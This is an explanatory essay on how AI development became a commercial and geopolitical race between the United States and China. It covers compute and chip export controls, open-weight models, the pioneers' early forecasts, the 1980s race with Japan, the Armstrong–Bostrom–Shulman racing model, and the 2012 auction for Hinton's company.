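# How AI research became a commercial and geopolitical race between the United States and China

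## What is the US-China AI race, and who is in it?

The US-China AI race is the competition between the United States and China to build, sell and use the most capable artificial intelligence (AI). Private companies do nearly all the building. The two governments subsidise some of this work, restrict some of it, and treat the outcome as a matter of national power. In 2012 there was little to compete over, because AI research was a small academic field whose leading figures mostly worked at universities, published their findings and moved easily between countries.

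American companies lead the race. Every model at the frontier between 2023 and the end of 2025 came from the United States, according to Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI capabilities. Chinese developers are some months behind. Samm Sacks of Johns Hopkins University told the Associated Press that the gap is "narrow and fragile" (*China closes AI technology gap with the U.S.*, 2026).

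### What it takes to build a frontier model

A frontier model is one of the most capable AI models of its time, and a frontier developer is a company that builds such models. Most frontier models are large language models, like those behind ChatGPT, which take in text (and often images) and produce text, computer code or commands for other software. A model consists of a very large set of numbers, called parameters or weights, that determine how it turns an input into an output. Kimi K3, which the Beijing start-up Moonshot AI released in July 2026, has 2.8 trillion parameters, according to the Chinese state news agency Xinhua in *China reshapes global AI landscape with trillion-parameter open-weight models* (2026).

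Training sets a model's weights, which begin as random numbers. A program feeds the model some text, and the model predicts what comes next. The program compares the prediction with the real text and adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the error. By learning to predict well over trillions of words, the model picks up grammar, facts and a good deal of reasoning. Developers then have the model attempt problems in mathematics, programming and office work, and the training program reinforces whatever led to good answers.

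All of this is arithmetic, in very large amounts. Compute is the field's word for the amount of calculation that training or running a model takes, and also for the chips that supply it. By a common rule of thumb, training needs about six operations for each parameter and each word of text (strictly, each fragment of a word). Take a model that applies 100 billion parameters to every word and trains on 10 trillion words:

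6 × 10¹¹ × 10¹³ = 6 × 10²⁴ operations

A top AI chip in 2023 performed roughly 400 trillion useful operations a second. One chip would take about 475 years to do the job, and ten thousand working in parallel would take about 17 days. Frontier developers now train on a much larger scale.

Running a finished model takes less computation per word than training it, about two operations per parameter, but that computation is repeated for every user and every answer. A company short of chips will therefore have a weaker next model and can serve fewer customers with its present one. The chips also need electricity. A data centre with 100,000 of them draws well over 100 megawatts, about as much as 100,000 American homes, and American companies have been building clusters of hundreds of thousands, as the analyst Kyle Chan writes in Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races* (2026). A developer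 also needs training data and researchers who know how to make the whole process work.

Chips matter most in the race between the two countries because they are the ingredient a government can most easily withhold. Researchers can move from one country to the other. Zhu Song-chun ran an AI centre at the University of California, Los Angeles, and spent a decade on projects for the Pentagon and the US National Science Foundation. In 2020 he took up posts in Beijing, where he leads a state-sponsored institute of 300 people who work on human-level AI, as Campbell recounts in *How China Caught Up on AI* (2026). Rivals can learn methods from published papers, and can even copy part of a finished model's ability by training their own model on its answers, which engineers call distillation. In *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question*, tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026) list distillation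 alongside smuggled chips, espionage and returning staff as ways Chinese models draw on the United States.

Advanced chips are harder to get. Nvidia, an American company, designs the most sought-after ones, and the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC makes them, mostly in Taiwan. The US government can decide which foreign customers Nvidia may supply. Robin Li, who heads the Chinese internet company Baidu, told Campbell that China was still "a few years" behind on chips, though catching up fast on models. Chinese developers have partly compensated by getting more out of each chip, and how much the shortage has held them back is disputed.

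After training a model, most leading American companies keep its weights on their own servers and sell access, while most leading Chinese developers publish the weights. Anyone with enough hardware can run a published, or "open-weight", model, alter it and build a product on it, and nobody can recall it afterwards. Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3 within weeks of its release. Chan sees publishing weights as a business strategy, since a free model attracts users who may later pay for support and integration. He wrote for Brookings that by early 2026 Chinese models had overtaken American ones in total downloads on platforms such as Hugging Face, a website where developers share models.

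### Three contests under one name

"The AI race" can mean any of three contests, and people often switch between them in the middle of an argument.

The commercial race is the competition between AI companies, including those in the same country, for researchers, capital, customers and the best model. One competitor is DeepSeek, a Chinese developer that began as a side project at a hedge fund. In November 2026 the Chinese business site TMTPost, in *梁文锋下山，DeepSeek在找什么？* ("What is DeepSeek looking for?"), relayed foreign press reports that the company had raised 105.5 billion yuan, about $15 billion. The lead investors were the battery maker CATL and the internet company Tencent, which develops its own models and so competes with DeepSeek.

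In the state rivalry, the two governments use laws, licences, subsidies and bans to compete for the economic and military benefits of AI. In October 2026 China's Ministry of Commerce proposed requiring developers to get government approval before sharing frontier models abroad, and the US Department of Homeland Security restricted DeepSeek and its models in civilian federal procurement. Brand and Lambert, in *Latest open artifacts (#25)* (2026), thought that observers had overreacted to the Chinese proposal, because it provides for automatic approval of open-source technology. Other analysts whom they trust suspected that the proposal was instead meant to prevent sales of Chinese start-ups to Western buyers. Beijing had already stopped Meta from acquiring one such company, Manus.

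The race to artificial general intelligence (AGI) is a more specific idea. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) describes AGI as AI that would perform most cognitive tasks at least as well as the most competent humans. Other authors require only ordinary human performance, and the Chinese term is closer to "general-purpose AI", which need not imply human-level ability. Superintelligence is AI far more capable than people. Since September 2026 the US administration has also used "Super Intelligence" as its name for AI of every kind, so an American official who uses the phrase may mean an ordinary chatbot.

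Some people believe the United States and China are racing to build AGI because the first to succeed would gain lasting dominance. An AI system that can do the work of AI researchers could help build a better successor, which could do the same in turn, so a lead of a few months might widen very quickly. The leader might then hold a decisive strategic advantage, meaning a lead large enough to dominate all rivals. In 2024 the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a programme to reach AGI modelled on the Manhattan Project, the wartime effort to build the atomic bomb. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum report in *Against racing to AGI* (2025) that Sam Altman of OpenAI and Dario Amodei of Anthropic, the heads of two leading American developers, have both argued that democracies must develop AGI before authoritarian states do. Alphabet (Google's parent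 company), Amazon, Meta and Microsoft announced $650 billion of AI spending for 2026, and Chan connects the American data-centre boom to the hope of AGI. Some of that spending would make sense even without that hope, because the companies need capacity to serve paying customers.

It is much less clear whether China is in this race. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a researcher at Cambridge, wrote in The Wire China in September 2025 that it does not appear to be racing towards AGI. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) quotes him as saying that the actual AGI race is among "predominantly US-headquartered companies". The Jamestown Foundation's *AGI Has Quietly Become Central to Beijing's AI Strategy* (2025) argues the opposite. It cites China's president, Xi Jinping, who called on the country to "seize the decisive opportunity" in AI, and Alibaba's chief executive, Wu Yongming, who said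 that AGI is a certainty and superintelligence the ultimate goal. But Xi's remark is about AI in general, and Wu speaks for a company. Baidu's Li, who also runs a large Chinese developer, told Campbell, "I don't think about AGI a lot." Chan was roughly right when he told a House committee in April 2026 that DeepSeek and Alibaba do talk about achieving AGI, while Chinese policymakers and the industry as a whole concentrate on efficient models, wide adoption and the use of AI in physical machines.

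A claim can be true of one of these contests and false of another. The state rivalry is by definition between the United States and China, but that description fits the commercial race poorly. OpenAI's closest competitors are Anthropic and Google, and all three are in California. American firms also buy Chinese models when the price is low enough. Airbnb's chief executive said in October 2025 that he preferred Alibaba's Qwen to ChatGPT because it was "fast and cheap".

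Axios, in *AI's global race in the dark* (2025), described the AI race as a competition with no clear prize, in which any edge soon disappears because innovations spread so quickly. That is a fair description of a market, where this year's leader can lose its customers next year, and of most rivalries between states. But people who believe in a race to AGI think there is a finish line. They argue for haste because only one side can cross it first. A politician who borrows their urgency to argue for, say, looser rules on data centres is relying on the same premise.

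Nvidia's H200 chip shows how the commercial race, the state rivalry and the race to AGI differ. Early in 2026 Washington let Nvidia sell the H200, its second most powerful chip, to Chinese companies, and Beijing then blocked the imports, presumably to protect demand for Chinese alternatives. The block was commercially harmful, because Nvidia lost sales and Chinese developers lost good hardware. It makes sense as a move in the state rivalry, because a country that depends on its rival's chips is vulnerable. But it is hard to reconcile with the idea that Beijing is sprinting towards AGI, since a government in that much of a hurry would be unlikely to turn compute away. Beijing may expect a long race and prefer to run it on its own chips, but in that case speed is not its first concern.

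### The main actors in December 2026

The American field is small. In *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab* (2026), Gul counts three companies that started out building AI models (OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI) and a handful of technology giants that took it up later, and judges that the contest at the top is largely between Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. In China, dozens of companies build competitive models, including unlikely ones such as a food-delivery service and a phone maker. Gul describes them as "competing as ferociously with one another as with their overseas rivals".

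| Developer | Background | Models |
|---|---|---|
| **United States** | | |
| OpenAI | AI company | GPT, ChatGPT |
| Anthropic | AI company | Claude |
| Google | Search and advertising | Gemini |
| xAI | AI company | Grok |
| Meta, Amazon, Nvidia | Social media; retail and cloud computing; chips | Llama (Meta), Nova (Amazon), Nemotron (Nvidia) |
| **China** | | |
| DeepSeek | Offshoot of a hedge fund | R1 (January 2025), V4-Pro (August 2026) |
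| Alibaba | Online retail and cloud computing | Qwen |
| Moonshot AI | Start-up | Kimi K3 (July 2026) |
| Zhipu, now Z.ai or Knowledge Atlas | Offshoot of Tsinghua University | GLM |
| ByteDance | Owner of TikTok | Doubao; Seedance, for video |
| Xiaomi | Phones and household devices | MiMo |
| Meituan | Food delivery | LongCat 2.0 (June 2026), which it trained on Chinese chips alone |
| Tencent, Baidu, Huawei, MiniMax, StepFun, Baichuan, SenseTime, iFlytek | Large technology firms and specialist AI companies | Various |

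Any such list dates quickly. DeepSeek's own record of its releases shows five new or updated models between April and October 2026.

Nvidia has a second and more important role as the main supplier of AI chips. It wants to sell to both countries, which puts it at odds with people in Washington who want to keep its best products out of China. *The 'AI Arms Race' is Unhinged* (Liu and Widder, 2026) compares what people said about the Nvidia chips that DeepSeek used to train R1, the model that made it famous. American officials described the chips as a leaky chokepoint, while Chinese state media described them as a failed blockade. Users of the American forum Reddit discussed Nvidia's share price. Engineers on Zhihu, a Chinese question-and-answer site, pointed out that DeepSeek still depended on CUDA, Nvidia's software for programming its chips.

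The US and Chinese governments are also in the race. The US government acts mainly through export controls, which require a licence before certain goods, software or technology go to a foreign buyer or user. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) writes and enforces them. President Donald Trump openly describes AI as a race, and declared in July 2025 that America had started it and was going to win it. The Chinese government supports its companies with tax relief and local subsidies, and its "AI+" plan of August 2025 aims to bring AI into 90% of the economy by 2030. The two governments also talk to each other. Xi visited Washington in September 2026, and AI was on the agenda again when he and Trump prepared to meet in Shenzhen in November.

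Hardly any of these companies worked on AI in 2012, and several did not exist yet. How did a small, open academic field become a contest between some of the world's richest companies and its two most powerful states? And did the field's pioneers fail to see this coming, as is often said?

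## What did the pioneers expect, and did anyone foresee a race?

The professors who invented AI mostly did not foresee a race, but several people who founded companies to build it did. By 2013, a group at Oxford had published a mathematical model of such a race.

The pioneers discussed here are academics and company founders. Geoffrey Hinton of the University of Toronto, Yoshua Bengio of the University of Montreal and Yann LeCun of New York University shared the 2018 Turing Award, the highest prize in computing, for their work on deep learning. Deep learning is the training of neural networks made of many layers of simple connected units. Nearly every system in today's race depends on it. Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman founded DeepMind in London in 2010. Sam Altman, Elon Musk and others founded OpenAI in San Francisco in 2015.

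Much of the evidence about what the pioneers expected comes from interviews they gave after ChatGPT appeared in November 2022. These recollections are weaker evidence than statements from the time, because the pioneers already knew how things had turned out, but some of them left both.

### The academics thought it was decades away

In May 2023, just after leaving Google, Hinton recalled to The New York Times (2023) that a few people had believed machines could become smarter than humans, but that he had thought this was "30 to 50 years or even longer away". He had given a similar estimate in The New Yorker's *The Philosopher of Doomsday* (2015), a profile of the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom, in which he told Bostrom that he expected human-level AI "no sooner than 2070". He also thought that political systems would use AI to terrorise people, but he said nothing there about governments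 competing for it.

His colleagues had similar views. LeCun told The Verge in 2017 that machines were not even close to a rat in general intelligence. Bengio, also speaking in hindsight, told a US Senate subcommittee in July 2023 that he and others had until recently thought human-level AI was decades or even centuries away. Most of the field agreed. When Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed 352 machine-learning researchers in 2016, their combined forecast was an even chance that machines would outperform people at every task by about 2061, which was too far off to give anyone much reason to hurry.

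"I have suddenly switched my views," Hinton then told MIT Technology Review, in an interview quoted by Fortune (2023). He now thought machines were very close to human intelligence and would go far beyond it. He also predicted that the competition between Google and Microsoft would grow into a global race that only global regulation could stop. *Why neural net pioneer Geoffrey Hinton is sounding the alarm on AI* (Brown) reports that, at a conference a few days later, he called the development of AI "inevitable" given competition between companies and between countries like the United States and China. By then, both kinds of competition were largely under way. Microsoft had put OpenAI's technology into its search engine three months earlier, and the US government had been restricting sales of AI chips to China since October 2022.

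### Hassabis hoped for a slow finish

DeepMind's founders expected human-level AI much sooner. At the end of 2011, Legg wrote on his blog that the most likely year was 2025 and the average of his forecast was 2028. Hassabis was already pitching investors a two-step business plan: solve intelligence, then use it to solve everything else. In a conversation at Stanford published by McDowell (2026), he recalled that the investors were "quite confused".

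In the same conversation he said that, with a magic wand, he would have built AGI in something like CERN, the laboratory near Geneva where physicists from many countries share the same machines. The best minds would have criticised each other's ideas and tried to understand each step before taking the next. AGI might have arrived ten years later, but society would not have had to wait for the benefits, because researchers could have applied parts of the technology to particular problems along the way. His example is AlphaFold, the DeepMind system that predicts the shapes of proteins. DeepMind released some 200 million predicted structures for anyone to use, and the work won him a share of a Nobel Prize in 2024.

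Hassabis told the Stanford audience that he had been worrying about a race for ten or fifteen years, and evidence from well before ChatGPT supports him. At a conference in January 2017, according to a partial transcript in Trustless Computing Association's *AI leaders agree on urgent need for global governance and oversight*, he said that the most capable developers should agree on safety procedures, and perhaps agree to spend three years verifying their systems. He wanted to avoid a "harmful race to the finish, where corner cutting starts happening", and expected this to be hard once national governments were involved. In early 2022, on DeepMind's own podcast, he imagined pausing as systems neared human level so that leading scientists and mathematicians could take them apart. A few weeks before the release of ChatGPT, he said in TIME's *DeepMind's CEO Helped Take AI Mainstream. Now He's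 Urging Caution* that he "would advocate not moving fast and breaking things". His wish for caution in the final stage is therefore genuine and long-standing, though he may have begun comparing it to CERN only later, and "plan" is a strong word for something he had no power to bring about.

A slow finish also required either that every leading developer agree to it or that one developer be far enough ahead to wait. At the same 2017 conference, Bostrom said that progress was hard to slow because too many forces were pushing it, and that the best hope was for whoever got there first to have enough of a lead to go slowly for a few months. ChatGPT ended any chance that DeepMind would have such a lead. Hassabis says that the effectiveness of language models was probably the only scientific surprise of his fifteen years at DeepMind. He had not expected a system to learn so much from the text of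 the internet without acting in the world through a robot or a simulation. Once systems could learn this way, AI became a product that companies could improve "with engineering and money".

Hassabis has sounded steadily more resigned since then. At the Paris AI summit in February 2025, he called for international rules because "otherwise you'll get nations competing" (Axios, *Google's Hassabis warns of AI race's hazards*, 2025). Two months later he told Perrigo (2025), in *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis on AI in the Military*, that cooperation between countries, companies and researchers in the final steps to AGI kept him awake at night. By April 2026 he was calling Google DeepMind "only one actor" among several leaders and the Chinese laboratories, Fortune (2026) reported. At Stanford he described "the most ferocious competitive environment" there had ever been, certainly in technology.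 He called it a "double race", in which companies were fighting for survival and the United States and China were also competing.

In the July 2026 essay *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*, he proposed a much more limited institution than a CERN, an American standards body that would test frontier models for up to 30 days before release. It could also coordinate a slowdown among the leading developers if matters became serious enough.

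### The race with Japan

The idea that states might race each other to develop AI predates DeepMind. In October 1981 Japan's Ministry of International Trade and Industry presented a ten-year programme to build what it called fifth-generation computers. Engineers defined the earlier generations by their hardware, from vacuum tubes to large integrated circuits. The new machines were meant to draw logical conclusions from large stores of facts, carry out many steps at once, hold conversations and translate between languages. The ministry set up an institute in Tokyo in 1982 and spent about $400 million over the decade.

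Americans were alarmed. Japanese firms were already taking the market for memory chips. In *The Fifth Generation* (1983), Edward Feigenbaum, a leading AI researcher at Stanford, and the writer Pamela McCorduck argued that Japan could win the computer industry and much economic power with it, and they called for a national response. The same year, the Pentagon's research agency, DARPA, launched the Strategic Computing Initiative and spent about $1 billion on it over ten years. DARPA promised the Army a self-driving vehicle, the Air Force an electronic assistant for pilots and the Navy a battle management system. *Strategic Computing* (2002), a history of the initiative by Alex Roland and Philip Shiman, describes how DARPA's leaders used the Japanese threat to win over Congress. Rival American computer firms pooled some of their research in a joint company, and Britain started its own programme.

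Neither Japan nor the United States produced a thinking machine. Both had invested heavily in software that followed rules written by hand, which worked on narrow problems but failed on messy ones. DARPA cut its AI funding sharply in the late 1980s. Japan ended its main programme in 1992 and offered the software free to anyone, including foreigners.

This episode had most of what people now find novel in the American contest with China: an Asian rival with an industrial plan, a Pentagon programme, and experts who told Congress that national leadership was at stake. Hinton was teaching at Carnegie Mellon University in Pittsburgh at the time. He told The New York Times that he moved to Canada because he did not want to take the Pentagon money that paid for most American AI research. The episode also gave researchers grounds to dismiss the next warning, because they had watched two governments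 spend heavily on AI and then seen a long slump in funding.

Some writers still expected competition to return. In 1993 the mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge told a symposium sponsored by NASA that superhuman intelligence would probably arrive within thirty years. He argued that laws against it would not work. Every advance in automation brought such a large economic and military advantage, he said, that a country that banned the advance would only ensure that someone else made it first.

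### A model of racing

Twenty years later, *Racing to the precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) turned that intuition into a mathematical model of how much safety competing teams would give up to be first.

They assume that the first true AI will be so powerful that only first place counts. There are *n* teams. Chance gives each one a capability *c*, which is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and a maximum, *μ*. Each team then chooses a level of safety *s*, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is

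score = *c* − *s*

and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works as intended with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*. The losers' precautions make no difference, because nobody ever switches on the losers' AI.

A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* stands for enmity. A team with *e* = 0 does not mind who wins, while a team with *e* = 1 regards a rival's success as no better than a disaster.

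Suppose two teams with *e* = 1 and *μ* = 1 both start with complete safety, and neither knows its own capability or its rival's. Each then has an even chance of winning. If one team cuts its safety by 0.01, its chance of winning rises by about 0.01, and because winning is worth 1 to it, it gains about 0.01. But it also takes on a 0.01 risk of disaster in the half of cases where it would have won anyway, which is an expected loss of 0.005. The team therefore gains more than it loses by cutting safety, and its rival has the same incentive.

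As both keep trimming, winning becomes worth less, because the winner's AI is more likely to fail. They stop when the gain from a further cut equals the cost:

0.01 × *s* = 0.01 × ½, so *s* = ½

Neither team can now do better by changing only its own safety level, a situation economists call a Nash equilibrium. The chance of disaster is 50%. Neither team has gained an advantage, because they are equally reckless and each still wins half the time. The expected value of the contest to each team has fallen from 0.5 to 0.25. For any number of teams that know nothing about capabilities, the equilibrium safety level is *s* = *μ*/(*en*), up to a maximum of 1.

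The risk of disaster depends on what the teams know about their capabilities. Suppose team A has a capability of 0.7 and team B has 0.4. If neither team knows either number, both choose a safety of 0.5, A wins, and the chance of disaster is 50%. If each knows only its own capability, in equilibrium each sets its safety at half its capability. A then chooses 0.35 and wins, with a 65% chance of disaster. A cuts safety further than it needs to because it cannot tell that B is weak.

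If each team knows both teams' capabilities, A knows it is 0.3 ahead and sets its safety at 0.3. B could draw level only by dropping all precautions, and would then be certain to cause a disaster, so it has no reason to try. A wins, with a 70% chance of disaster.

These figures are for one pair of capabilities. Averaging over all the capabilities that chance might hand out, the formulas of Armstrong and colleagues give the following chances of disaster:

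| Teams | Enmity (*e*) | Maximum capability (*μ*) | Teams know nothing | Each knows its own capability | All know everything |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 5 | 1 | 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 1 | 60% | 72% | 67% |
| 2 | 1 | 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |

Less enmity always makes the race safer. So does a higher *μ*, because skill then decides more of the outcome and a team gains less by cutting corners. More teams usually make the race more dangerous, except when each team knows only its own capability and skill matters a great deal. With *e* = 0.5 and *μ* = 5, for example, going from two teams to five lowers the chance of disaster from 3% to about 1.3%, because only weak teams take risks and a weak team seldom beats four others.

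Armstrong and colleagues were surprised to find that, in their model, teams that know nothing, even about their own abilities, are never worse off than teams that know more. In 2013 they thought real researchers were close to that state, since nobody knew how hard AI would be or which route would lead there. Developers now publish their scores on shared tests and outsiders rank new AI models soon after release, so each company has a fair idea of how far ahead or behind it is. If the 2013 model is right, this knowledge makes the race more dangerous.

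The percentages depend on the values put into the model. Its teams make a single choice and agree about the odds of disaster, whereas actual developers disagree widely about how dangerous AI is. The model also treats safety only as a disadvantage. In *Can AI Remain Safe as Companies Race to Develop It?* (Conn, 2017), John Havens of the engineers' association IEEE objected that a company that skimps on safety loses the chance to offer a better product. His objection holds where customers can see the fault, as with a chatbot that insults them, but it is weaker where the danger is rare and falls on everybody, which is the case Armstrong and colleagues had in mind.

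### Warnings the industry signed

Bostrom brought the argument to a wide audience in *Superintelligence* (2014). He discusses how large a lead a project would need to gain a decisive strategic advantage, whether governments would take over promising projects, and how a race would tempt developers to neglect safety. He proposes that developers commit in advance to building superintelligence for the benefit of all humanity. The book sold well, but many prominent AI researchers considered its premises implausible or a distraction. The New Yorker reported that Oren Etzioni, who ran the Allen Institute for AI in Seattle, spoke of a "Frankenstein complex", and noted that AI systems could then barely guide a robot to open a door.

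Within a little over two years the field had adopted some of Bostrom's language. In January 2017 researchers and executives met at Asilomar, California, and drew up 23 principles, published as the Future of Life Institute's *Asilomar AI Principles* (2017). The fifth, titled "Race Avoidance", reads: "Teams developing AI systems should actively cooperate to avoid corner-cutting on safety standards." The eighteenth is that an arms race in lethal autonomous weapons should be avoided. The last is that superintelligence should benefit all humanity "rather than one state or organization", which is close to Bostrom's proposal. About 1,200 AI and robotics researchers signed the principles. According to the Future of Life Institute's programme, Hassabis, LeCun and Bengio were all on a panel about when human-level AI might come. Hassabis gave his warning of a harmful race to the finish at this conference.

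That year Dafoe, a political scientist then at Yale, told an audience in Boston that superhuman AI would transform international politics and could destabilise it. *Avoiding the Precipice*, a workshop report (Afanasjeva, Feyereisl and colleagues, 2017), explored ways to prevent a winner-takes-all race for AGI. Its contributors included Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a Cambridge researcher who argued in 2025 that China was not in such a race.

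The most concrete promise came from a developer, OpenAI. In its April 2018 Charter, it worried that late-stage AGI development would become "a competitive race" that left developers too little time to make their systems safe. OpenAI promised to stop competing with and start helping any "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" that came close to building AGI before it did. A typical trigger would be "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years".

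The promise made sense in the Oxford model, because a team that joins the leader reduces the number of teams by one, and a team willing to help a rival win has an enmity close to zero. But it was easy to escape, because OpenAI would decide for itself whether a rival shared its values and was close enough, and would settle the details case by case. The Charter also committed OpenAI to staying at the cutting edge of AI capabilities, on the ground that advocacy alone would not be enough, so OpenAI would be judging its rivals while competing with them.

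OpenAI's *Planning for AGI and beyond*, from early 2023, repeats the promise. In April 2026 OpenAI issued new principles that omit it, according to index.vn's *OpenAI updates guiding principles with three key changes since the 2018 version*, though the Charter was still on the company's website that August. OpenAI has never invoked the promise.

### What they missed

Well before the race became obvious, it was common knowledge among people who thought about advanced AI that competitors would cut corners because their rivals might, and that everyone would end up worse off. Hassabis made the same argument at Stanford in 2026, when he said that the leading developers were in a prisoner's dilemma. People did not foresee some of the race's specifics.

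The speed of AI progress surprised the academics and most of their colleagues, but it surprised DeepMind's founders much less. In 2026 Hassabis expected AGI in 2030, give or take a year, only slightly later than Legg had forecast in 2011.

The rivalry between the United States and China is harder to find in the early warnings. The teams in the Oxford model are anonymous, though its inventors mention building trust between nations. At Asilomar, Hassabis spoke of national governments in general. In August 2017 Conn wrote, for the Future of Life Institute, that companies "especially" in China were trying to catch up with American and European ones and perhaps beat them. This was perceptive, but those companies had already begun to catch up. Before then, people who had a rival state in mind were mostly thinking back to Japan.

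Commercial competition was broadly predictable. "If your competitor is racing toward AI and you don't, they will crush you," Musk said in 2017, as quoted by Conn. But the theorists had modeled a race for a single prize at the end, with no earnings along the way. Unfinished AI turned out to be worth a great deal of money years before AGI, so companies had reason to race long before the "late stage" that worried OpenAI. The Charter is wrong about openness for a similar reason. OpenAI expected safety and security concerns to reduce what it published, but in Semafor's *Google DeepMind’s Demis Hassabis and the paradox of AI progress*, Hassabis blamed commercial pressure for companies now sharing less.

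Altman nearly foresaw how the competition would start. In May 2015 he wrote to Musk that humanity almost certainly could not be stopped from developing AI, and that it would be good "for someone other than Google to do it first". His email, which Not For Private Gain's *An Open Letter* reproduces, suggested a "Manhattan Project for AI" under some kind of nonprofit. He saw a company as the rival, and he did not mention chips or data centres. He thought the project needed people, and believed he could get "many of the top ~50".

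## How did companies come to compete for AI researchers?

In 2012, companies had very few deep learning experts to choose from. The field's main conference, now called NeurIPS, drew 1,676 people that December, according to NeurIPS (2025), and most of them worked on other kinds of machine learning. During the week of the conference, four companies bid for a professor and two students from Toronto who had won an image-recognition contest by a surprisingly wide margin two months earlier.

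### Two graphics cards

The contest was the ImageNet Large-Scale Visual Recognition Challenge. Its organisers gave each team about 1.2 million photographs, which people had sorted into 1,000 categories. The team trained a program on them, and the program then had to label photographs it had not been trained on. It had five guesses for each one and failed only if all five were wrong. The winning program failed on 15.3% of the photographs and the runner-up on 26.2%.

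Researchers later called the winner AlexNet, after Alex Krizhevsky, who built it with his fellow student Ilya Sutskever under Geoffrey Hinton's supervision. The runner-up looked for visual features that engineers had designed by hand, whereas AlexNet, a neural network, learned its own. In *ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*, the three report that they reached the 15.3% error rate by averaging the predictions of seven networks. A single network had an error rate of 18.2%, which would still have won easily.

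Krizhevsky trained the basic network in five to six days on two GTX 580 graphics cards, which Nvidia sold to video-game players for about $500 each. Training a neural network consists mostly of multiplications and additions that do not depend on one another's results. A graphics chip can do a great many of these at once, because a game has to work out the colours of a whole screen of pixels many times a second. The job was also small by later standards. Running one photograph through AlexNet takes about 1.4 billion operations, and adjusting the weights afterwards takes about twice as many again. Krizhevsky ran through the 1.2 million photographs about 90 times:

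1.4 × 10⁹ × 3 × 1.2 × 10⁶ × 90 ≈ 5 × 10¹⁷ operations

Two GTX 580 graphics cards could finish that much computation in under two days at their theoretical top speed, which left time to spare even at a third of that speed. Training a model with 100 billion parameters on 10 trillion words of text takes more than ten million times as much computation.

Each card had only three gigabytes of memory, too little for the whole network, so Krizhevsky put half of the artificial neurons on each card and let the cards exchange data only at certain layers. He also used a simple type of neuron that passes on a positive input unchanged and turns a negative one into zero. In a smaller test, a network of these neurons learned six times faster than one with the usual kind.

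Google already had its own neural-network project. In June 2012 its researchers had described a network that used 16,000 processor cores to learn to recognise cats from YouTube videos. The Toronto group had now beaten every other entrant with hardware that a student could afford. They also wrote that their results could improve "simply by waiting for faster GPUs and bigger datasets" (GPUs are graphics chips). A large internet company did not have to wait, because it could buy the chips and already had the data, but it lacked people who knew how to make such networks learn.

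### The auction at Lake Tahoe

Baidu, the Chinese search company, made the first offer. Kai Yu led its deep-learning effort, having moved there earlier in 2012 from the Silicon Valley laboratory of the Japanese company NEC. Yu knew better than most people how good AlexNet was. His own team had won the first ImageNet contest in 2010, he recalls in *Horizon Robotics*, a Baillie Gifford podcast transcript. The best program that year failed on 28.2% of the test photographs, while AlexNet failed on only 17% of the same photographs.

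In *Genius Makers* (2021), the journalist Cade Metz reports that Baidu then offered about $12 million to hire Hinton, Krizhevsky and Sutskever for a few years. Hinton suspected that other companies would pay more, and Baidu agreed to let him ask them. The three men formed a company, DNNresearch, which had no products and no plans to make any. Hinton explained why in a 2025 conversation summarised in TeamDay's *Hinton & Jeff Dean*. He said companies have separate budgets for salaries and acquisitions, and "one's 10 times bigger than the other".

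Baidu, Google, Microsoft and DeepMind bid in the auction, which Hinton ran from his hotel room at Lake Tahoe during the conference there. They emailed him their bids, and each bid had to exceed the last by at least $1 million. The auction would end if an hour passed without a higher bid. DeepMind was two years old and could offer shares but little cash, so it dropped out early. Microsoft gave up at around $22 million. Google and Baidu continued to $44 million, when Hinton stopped the auction and sold to Google.

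He could probably have gotten more money. But he had spent part of that summer working at Google and liked the people there, and Metz writes that he cared more about finding the right home for his research than about a few million more. He also couldn't sit down, and therefore couldn't fly, because of a back condition, so working for a company in Beijing would have been hard.

Google paid almost $15 million a person to employ Hinton and two of his students by buying their company. The University of Toronto's announcement of the sale, *Google acquires U of T neural networks company*, omits the price but mentions that Google had recently donated $600,000 to Hinton's research group. The purchase price was more than seventy times that donation. Hinton kept a part-time post in Toronto, while both students moved to Google.

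A Chinese company was therefore in the competition from the start. If Hinton had let the bidding continue, Sutskever, who helped found OpenAI three years later, might have gone to work for Baidu. Baidu also behaved much like the American companies. Yu says that Robin Li, its chief executive, wanted machine learning to make better use of Baidu's data. Yu's team used it for voice and image search, for ranking search results and for predicting which advertisements people would click on. About six months after Yu joined, Li was so impressed by the team's demonstrations that he wrote to the entire company, telling every technical team and product manager to learn about deep learning. Neither government plays a part in these accounts.

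### What DeepMind's founders asked for

DeepMind had lost the auction, but it had seen what companies would pay for a few researchers. In December 2013 it presented a program that had learned to play seven Atari video games using only the screen's pixels and the score. That same month Facebook hired Yann LeCun to run a new AI laboratory and let him keep his post at New York University. Facebook also wanted DeepMind, but *Google Beat Facebook for DeepMind, Creates Ethics Board* (Efrati, 2014) reported in January 2014 that Google had bought it. Estimates of the price for DeepMind, which had several dozen staff and little to sell, ranged from $400 million to $650 million.

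*Ego, fear and money* (Metz, Weise and colleagues, 2023) describes two conditions that DeepMind's founders obtained when they sold the company to Google. Google could not use DeepMind's technology for military purposes, and an independent board of technologists and ethicists would oversee any AGI that DeepMind built. Google's agreement was remarkable, because a company of its size does not normally let the staff of a small acquisition restrict how it uses what it bought. It presumably agreed because the founders had another buyer and because few people anywhere could do what their staff did.

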